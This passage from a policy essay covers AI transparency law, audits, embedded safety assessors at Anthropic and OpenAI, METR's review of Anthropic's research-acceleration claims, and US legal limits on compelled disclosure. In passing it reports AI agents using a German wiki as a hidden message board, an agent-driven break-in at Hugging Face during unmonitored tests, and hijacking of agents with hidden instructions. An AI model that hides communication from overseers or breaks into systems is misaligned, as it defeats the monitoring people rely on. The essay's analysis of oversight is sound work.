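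Those chatbots are old, and people who now talk to AI every day might not hang up so quickly. Still, both studies help explain why companies stay silent. Suppose a company loses 16% of its customers' trust if it admits to using AI, and 24% if it is exposed. A company that stays silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. This supports the premise that companies will not disclose enough voluntarily. A general duty at least stops silent companies from gaining an advantage over honest ones.

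Customers should be wary of a bad lending agent, but being told only that AI is involved makes them trust a good one less too. The notice would be more useful if it included information that helped customers tell the two apart, such as the error rates of the agent and of the loan officers it replaced.

More detail can also make people worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see exactly how the model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. A bank that shows its loan officers every factor behind a recommendation should test whether they catch more errors or fewer as a result.

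### Expert readers and the format they need

Supporters of disclosure can reply that most of it was never meant for ordinary readers. Few shareholders study company accounts, but analysts do, and everyone else benefits from their work. Hardly any borrowers read the home loan data that American lenders have also had to publish since the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. In 1988, the journalist Bill Dedman used such data to show that banks in Atlanta lent far more in white neighbourhoods than in black ones with similar incomes. The following year, Congress made lenders report applicants' race, sex and income as well.

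This is a good answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider for facts about how a system treats people in general. But experts also differ in what they need. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that test scores may help a researcher or customer but will mean little to most investors. They want AI companies to follow financial reporting by using the same topics and methods every year, a fixed timetable, and formats that allow comparison between companies. Both have an interest in the idea, since Wallace works for an organisation that publishes such recommendations and Allison-Hope advises it, but the experience of the two indices also supports it.

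Wan and colleagues needed weeks to find the information for six companies that sent no report, because it was scattered over websites, technical papers and model documentation. Two experts marking the same answer disagreed about one time in nine (138 of 1,300 cases) over whether a company had disclosed the information. An AI agent did the same search and found extra information on 8 to 17 questions per company. It also missed facts on 4 to 16 questions and returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. Newer agents would presumably do better. Automated searching makes long documents less of a problem, but it can't find a number that a company never published.

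Published numbers can be hard to use too. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, Joshi (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's report that it blocked 88% of attempts to hijack an experimental agent with hidden instructions. Without knowing which attacks the company tried, a reader can't compare this figure with another developer's.

Suppose the bank is choosing between its present lending agent and a competitor's. Both firms tested their agents on 2,000 applications.

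| | Present agent | Competing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with self-employed applicants | 18 of 200 (9%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Mistakes with all other applicants | 42 of 1,800 (2.3%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Overall error rate in the test | 3% | 3.4% |
| Expected error rate at this bank, where 30% of applicants are self-employed | 4.3% | 3.3% |

At this bank, the competitor would make about 90 fewer mistakes than the present agent in every 9,000 decisions. It would still rank below the present agent on overall error rate, because its test included more of the difficult cases. The bank can find this out only if both firms publish the counts for each group and define "self-employed" and "mistake" in the same way.

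A disclosure format for experts needs common definitions, and counts as well as percentages. Each figure should include a date and the version of the system it describes, and old figures should stay available so that readers can follow trends. The file should also be machine-readable. The format should show why an entry is blank. Staufer and colleagues distinguished between facts they could not find, things that definitely did not exist, and questions that did not apply. A company filling in its own form could add "we have not tested this" and "we know but will not publish it", since a buyer would respond to those two answers very differently.

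Disclosures written for experts also need experts who will read them. The Agent Index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would not cover the lending agent, and few journalists will investigate a product that only a handful of banks use. The reader for such products will probably be a financial supervisor or a large customer, if there is one at all. And no expert can do the most important check on Ms Berger's letter for her, because she is the one who knows whether she missed a payment in March.

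## Checking whether disclosures are true

Ms Berger can check the bank's claim about a missed payment against her own account statements, but she can't check whether the lending agent gets 3% of applications wrong. The bank could check this by running its own trial, but it may rely on a published figure instead.

A disclosure that nobody can check may do more harm than no disclosure. Suppose the software firm honestly reports its 3% error rate, while a rival whose agent gets 6% wrong reports 2%. A bank that believes both figures will buy the worse agent. If neither firm had published anything, the bank would probably have tried both agents on old applications and chosen the better one. The honest firm also loses a sale, which gives it a reason to understate its own error rate next year.

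A disclosure that nobody can check when it is made may still be checked later. If it is false, customers may have grounds to sue and a prosecutor can quote it, as in California's suit against OpenAI. If a lie earns a company 200,000 euros and exposure would cost it a million, lying is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below one in five. Checks can therefore deter lies without catching all of them, provided companies expect to be checked.

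### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can detect | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents sent to a regulator | Missing sections, late reports, contradictions between public and confidential versions | Taxpayers, or developers through fees, as in Illinois | The law often keeps the documents secret |
| Outside audit | Whether the company did what the law and its own policies require | The company | In Illinois the developer must publish the report, but in redacted form |
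| Assessors working inside the company | Evidence that the company left out or misread | Often the assessor's donors, while the company supplies computing power | The company can remove confidential parts and sometimes ask for a delay |
| Employees who report wrongdoing | Problems that the company knows about and hides | The employee, who may lose a job | The company, through confidentiality contracts, unless the law protects the report |

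A regulator that only reads what companies send will probably miss a lie that a company tells consistently. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed the European Commission to investigate developers of general-purpose models more directly. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

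The developer can't veto the Commission's findings, although the Commission has to protect trade secrets when it publishes them. Knowing where to look is a harder problem, because readers can seldom tell from a document what its writer left out. An auditor, an assessor or an employee could tell the Commission which test or which week to examine.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers covered by Illinois SB 315 must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for meeting them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Those obligations include following the developer's own published safety framework, so the audit also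 covers the promises in that framework.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law's civil penalties also apply to a developer that skips the audit.

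The law is more specific about auditors' competence than about their independence. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law calls for an "independent" auditor, but Levi and colleagues mention no rule against auditors who own shares in the developer, sell it other services or hope to work there. Firms that audit company accounts have detailed rules on such conflicts.

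Anthropic has set a stricter test for its own evaluators. They should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). An Illinois auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would fail that test.

Auditing standards also depend on some agreement about what a good audit of the subject looks like. Accountants have had generations to reach that agreement, but for frontier AI the work has only begun, with efforts such as AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work.

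### Whether there are enough auditors

METR's recent investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the work involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or more than half of one person's working year, to investigate one question about one company.

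A safety framework under California's law covers ten matters. If an auditor spent half as long on each as METR spent on its single question, auditing one developer would take about three specialists working full-time for a year, and auditing ten developers would take about 30. This is closer to an upper estimate, because an audit of compliance may well be quicker than original research. Even so, 30 specialists would probably be hard to recruit, because they need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a developer has missed, and the developers want to hire the same people.

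*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, illustrates how closely researchers, developers and regulators are connected. By the time it came out in November 2026, one of the 18 writers and advisers it names had joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' reports. The report discloses these moves. It also concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

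Money seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for the best-known evaluator. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Large consulting firms could supply more people, and Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. But these firms often want to sell other services to the companies they assess, so the missing detail on independence matters. Illinois has some time to add it before the 2028 start date.

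### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Assessors who work inside a company can follow a question from one document to the next and ask the people who wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI began programmes for such assessors in autumn 2026. No law required the programmes, though companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

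Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

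Their terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger Mowshowitz's survey of all four, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), show.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto a report |
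| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential facts, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
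| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing models during training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The press noticed that Anthropic has less control over METR. For example, Boero (2026) states in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot silence the evaluators.

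OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

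In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

The ban on Transluce publishing about internal models is probably the most damaging restriction in the table. A developer's most capable models often spend months in internal use, and the public has no other way of learning about them. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone above the company's managers will read them. It can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

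Requiring Apollo to get confirmation from OpenAI is easier to defend, because what an employee says in casual conversation may be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI hold back an inconvenient fact that Apollo can't establish by other means. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is useful, but readers still won't know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

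Payment is a smaller problem for these assessors than it is for auditors. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, only computing power, equipment and desks. Goodfire's position is less comfortable because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. But even an unpaid assessor depends on the company for its next invitation and might soften a report to get one.

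METR's record at Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report had too few participants and badly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

### METR's review of Anthropic

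In August 2026, Anthropic published another risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the confidential version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used data in the confidential version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

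METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This seems right, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.2. The public sentence may have been true, but it understated what Anthropic believed. Anyone with both versions could have found this in an afternoon, so a regulator that receives confidential reports should routinely compare them with the public ones.

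The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for acceleration. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

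METR published a second, much larger study on the same day as its review. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

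Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Readers can examine only part of the reasoning. METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The main published evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A sceptic could therefore accept every published number and still believe that little has changed. To accept the figure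 of "about twice", readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, and METR said they were relying on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster.

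This is a better reason for redaction than most, because the study is about what makes AI research faster, and faster research is the danger it examines. A table of which methods helped most would be useful to every competitor. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. The argument also doesn't apply to a government body that must keep what it sees secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

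METR had the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and used it to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed the benchmark score was the whole case.

Earlier reviews had fewer redactions, although METR had weaker rights. In September, Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's pre-release test (METR, 2026). In October, it could have vetoed a review of another part of the August report but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the confidential report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, notes few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Ranking companies by how much they redact would be a mistake, because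 an assessor who sees more confidential information will have more to leave out.

Giving assessors deep access also creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask assessors for strong security before sharing files with them.

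### Employees who report wrongdoing

Assessors can miss problems they don't think to ask about. An employee may know about a problem that no outsider would have thought to look for, such as OpenAI's agents using a German wiki as a message board.

Illinois prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of its law, and from using rules or contracts to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also offer a way to report problems anonymously inside the company. California's SB 53 has similar protections, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who noticed a false safety claim would have to rely on more general laws for protection.

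These protections are much stronger for reports of broken rules than for reports of misleading statements. If an Anthropic employee had leaked the confidential estimate in August and the Illinois law had already applied, the employee would have had to argue that the public wording violated the law, even though "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate.

Embedded assessors could give worried employees someone independent to talk to. Under Apollo's terms, however, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees who want to stay anonymous are unlikely to approach them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

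In autumn 2026, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. NPR's report does not show that the dismissals were related to that work, but they may still make other staff more careful about talking to outsiders. A direct, confidential line from employees to the regulator would help whatever the reason for the dismissals.

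### Do audits check procedure instead of safety?

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether its models are safe. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor may find only that the company used the safeguards it considered appropriate, which would give the public little assurance that the models are safe.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort on verifying claims and more on investigating open questions. These investigators should also publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a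 friendly one.

Much of this is persuasive, but checking procedures can still prevent harm. OpenAI was not monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor with a list of tests and a list of monitored systems could have noticed the gap without a theory of why AI agents misbehave. An audit like the one in Illinois would also have made someone outside OpenAI say whether the company broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor has to explain each deviation.

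Investigators can also find it difficult to publish their evidence. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to the ideal of doing so in its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it did not share its prompts or code. METR's study of Anthropic ten weeks later fell well short because Anthropic held the evidence and controlled its release. Independent investigators, like auditors, therefore need the right to publish.

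How much an audit can find depends mainly on how specific the developer's promises are. According to Ziosi and colleagues, early choices will shape SB 53, including how detailed safety frameworks are and which companies the law should cover. They describe the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. They want California to have more capable assessors, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can do all AI research by itself. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this preparation is urgent, and that the state will need access to evidence the public can't see.

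The objection is much weaker for the lending agent, because people can measure how often it is wrong. An auditor who reran the software firm's 2,000 test applications could check the arithmetic but not whether the firm had picked easy cases. A better test would repeat the firm's comparison with loan officers on 500 old applications drawn at random from the bank's own files. If the firm's 3% is right for this bank, the agent should get about 15 wrong. An auditor who rejected the figure at 23 or more mistakes would reject a correct figure about 3% of the time, and would catch a true error rate of 6% about 93% of the time. The bank should choose the auditor and the files, even if the software firm pays.

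## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

A bank can demand test results as a condition of buying a lending agent, and the software firm selling it can refuse and lose the sale. A state that wants the same results has to order the firm to hand them over or publish them. In the United States, companies fight such orders on three grounds: the information is their property, the order forces them to speak, and the federal government, not the state, has authority over the matter.

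### Trade secrets

Information is generally a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. Forcing a company to publish a trade secret can count as a taking because the company can no longer keep rivals from using it.

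Whether publishing a company's trade secrets counts as a taking of property depends largely on what the company could expect when it handed the information over. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. Before 1972, the law did not address whether the agency could publish such data. From 1972 to 1978, it guaranteed that trade secrets would be protected, and after that it allowed the agency to publish health and safety data even if they were secret. The Supreme Court held that publication could be a taking only if the data were submitted under that guarantee. When Monsanto submitted data after 1978 in return for permission to sell its pesticides, it knew the agency could publish them.

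A legislature can therefore avoid most takings claims by announcing a duty before companies commit themselves. California's training data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), was signed in 2024 but covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that this could strengthen a takings claim. AI developers in 2022 also had much less reason than a pesticide maker to expect that a state would require disclosure.

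Statutes usually protect sensitive information by requiring only summaries or allowing redactions. SB 53 lets developers make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They decide what to redact, and the statute doesn't assign anyone to approve their decisions.

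Oregon's experience with drug prices suggests that companies will use such exceptions freely. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug makers to report the reasons for large price rises. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and by the end of 2023 the industry put the total above 10,500. The state had not published any of them by August 2025, according to the appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit over the law, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025). Oregon's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have made officials cautious, but even without one, officials would find it easier to leave thousands of claims alone than to assess them.

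The EU court's Dun & Bradstreet judgment set out a better approach, in which an authority or court examines the alleged secret and decides how much to reveal. That process is slow, but a legislature could settle the most common disputes in advance. The lending agent's scoring formula and the workings of its fraud filter are plausible trade secrets. Its error rate is a much weaker candidate, because a rival with a better agent could use the figure to win customers, but no rival could use it to improve an agent. Some definitions of a trade secret are still loose enough to cover error rates. A statute could bar companies from redacting test results and incident counts, much as Congress did for pesticide safety data in 1978.

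### When a state may require a company to speak

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. How strong a state's justification for a disclosure duty must be depends on the kind of statement the duty requires.

| Test | Typical statement | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
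| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is a reasonable fit for it |
| Strict scrutiny | Political opinions and most other compelled speech | The duty serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding a plain fact about his own terms.

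The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since found limits to this rule in several cases. In 2023 it blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California prescribed no definitions and described the law as a transparency measure, but the court applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting requirement probably unconstitutional, because a company that defines hate speech takes a side in a political argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same judges rejected a duty on online businesses to report how their products might harm children and how they would reduce the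 risk.

The court in the Oregon drug case reached the opposite result, by two votes to one. Koh wrote for the majority that a company can list what it considered when raising a price "as a matter of historical fact", without giving an opinion. Judge Carlos Bea dissented, arguing that explaining a price means judging which reasons mattered. Oregon's lawyer had helped the state's case by telling the court that an answer as brief as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. Such an answer would probably be of little use to a patient or a hospital.

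The Supreme Court may hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026, it asked the federal government whether it should. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court goes on to hear 70–75% of cases in which it asks for the government's view. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, wants the law struck down. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the petition also raises the question of whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is among the companies that filed a brief in the case.

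### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has its own case about compelled disclosure. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind it. The summary has to cover twelve topics. They include where the datasets came from or who owns them, how many data points they contain and of what types, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. There is no exemption for small companies, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, though some security, aviation and military systems are exempt. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through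 the state's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a short summary of the training data for its chatbot, Grok, which it said gave away no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law until the case ended.

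Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The first of xAI's three claims was that California was taking its trade secrets without payment. To win on that claim, xAI had to identify the secrets, but its complaint mostly described what AI companies in general do. It never alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. A precise public description would give a trade secret away, but courts can let a company file the details under seal.

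xAI came closer with its free-speech claim. Bernal noted that AB 2013 makes developers speak directly to the public, which normally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought it probably was commercial, because the summaries help people choose between AI products, and so he applied the intermediate test. xAI argued that no consumer could usefully compare models on the basis of their training data, and Bernal thought this strained credulity. But he had too little evidence to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires.

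Finally, xAI claimed that the law is too vague to follow because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset". Bernal pointed out that the company's own complaint used the word throughout without apparent trouble.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and developers still have to publish their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI raises the same concern in its brief in the Oregon case, arguing that if the drug law stands, a state could demand any information that might interest consumers.

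In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, Harrow and Rashkovich (2026) defend AB 2013 by calling the training data summary it requires "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison works well legally because courts have long accepted lists of what is in a product, but it is less accurate as a description of what developers publish. OpenAI's summary sorts its data into four broad categories: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator couldn't tell from it whether a model was trained on her drawings.

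Yet this vagueness is a large part of California's defence. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted general summaries without suing, and that if the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance forces it to reveal any secrets. Oregon similarly defended its drug law by telling the court that a few words would be enough to comply. A state that makes this argument in court may find it awkward to demand more detail later.

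### Facts and judgments in an AI disclosure

No American court has yet applied these tests to most of the entries in the lending agent's file. The First Amendment isn't relevant to the EU bank, but it might be to the bank's suppliers if they sold the agent in Colorado. Whether a state could require an entry probably depends more on how the state words the question than on the entry's subject.

| Subject | A factual answer | An answer that requires judgment |
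|---|---|---|
| Errors | The agent got 60 of 2,000 test applications wrong | The agent is accurate enough for lending |
| Autonomy | It decides on loans of up to 5,000 euros alone | It operates under appropriate human oversight |
| Override | In a test, the shutdown took 47 minutes | Staff remain in full control |
| Catastrophic risk | The model completed 4 of 20 test attacks on a power company's network | The remaining risk is acceptable |

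An error rate is about as factual as a statement can be, provided the state defines an error. An autonomy level such as "Level 3" would be close to a fact if a statute defined the levels as precisely as the scale for cars does, but little more than an opinion if each company chose its own scale. The answers in the middle column are also the ones readers can use. For most of the file, then, a legislature that asks for numbers gets more useful disclosures and a requirement that is easier to defend under free-speech law.

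No test measures catastrophic risk directly. Someone has to judge what a result on twenty simulated attacks means for a real power company, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise those judgments. *NetChoice* casts doubt on that requirement. The businesses in that case had to report risks in their own words, and to the state rather than the public, but the duty still failed in court. Bea, dissenting in the drug case, stresses that neither *NetChoice* nor *X Corp.* involved a state telling companies what to think.

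There are good arguments that SB 53 is constitutional. The *NetChoice* court objected that California was turning businesses into "censors for the State" by making them decide which material might harm children. SB 53 concerns risks such as whether a model could help someone black out a city, which have little to do with editorial choices. Financial regulators have also long required companies to explain their own reasoning. Koh cites a rule that makes them describe what their executive pay is designed to reward. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, so SB 53 might survive even strict scrutiny.

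Any prediction about how SB 53 would fare in court is unreliable until the Supreme Court acts on the drug case, but some parts of the law are more open to challenge than others. A duty to publish which tests a developer ran, and their results, looks fairly safe, while a duty to publish the developer's own judgment of the risk is more doubtful. Courts normally strike out only the invalid part of a statute, so a legislature could help protect the first duty by putting the two in separate clauses.

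### Federal pre-emption and the end of Colorado's 2024 act

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject entirely. A president cannot do either alone, so Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump signed in December 2025, relies mostly on federal agencies. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an example of excessive regulation. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

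xAI sued to stop Colorado's act, with its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, on 9 April 2026, arguing that designing an AI model is a form of speech and that the act would force it to rebuild its product around Colorado's idea of fairness. It also claimed that the act violated due process and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden trade with other states. On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. Three days later the court put enforcement on hold, at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's own attorney general. The governor signed the replacement, a law built on notices, on 14 May.

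No judge ruled on xAI's arguments. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) suggests that the lawsuit at least partly influenced the new law. Colorado had spent two years delaying the old act and failing to amend it, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way.

Congress could do much more than an executive order could. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it proved in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state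 laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The precise wording of a federal preemption clause matters. If Congress sets a minimum, Illinois can keep its yearly audits and other states can add to them. If Congress sets a maximum, or bars states from regulating frontier models at all, Illinois could lose the audits before the first one begins in 2028. A single national standard would spare developers from reporting one incident under several definitions and deadlines, but Congress could provide that benefit without lowering the standard.

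### What legislators gain and lose by choosing disclosure

Colorado, like California with SB 53, settled for disclosure after a broader approach failed. Morgan shares Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the state little, and calls it "the feckless legislator's favorite tool". The criticism has some merit, but the new laws also have practical advantages. For example, a bank can tell whether it sent a notice within 30 days far more easily than whether its care was "reasonable". Colorado's replacement law also drops the old exemption for small businesses.

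Suppose a bank in Colorado uses an AI lending agent that refuses women more often than men with the same finances. Under the 2024 act, the bank would have had to look for that risk and take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the new act, it can send each woman an accurate refusal letter without breaking the disclosure rules. Other laws still prohibit discrimination in lending, but someone has to discover the pattern before using them.

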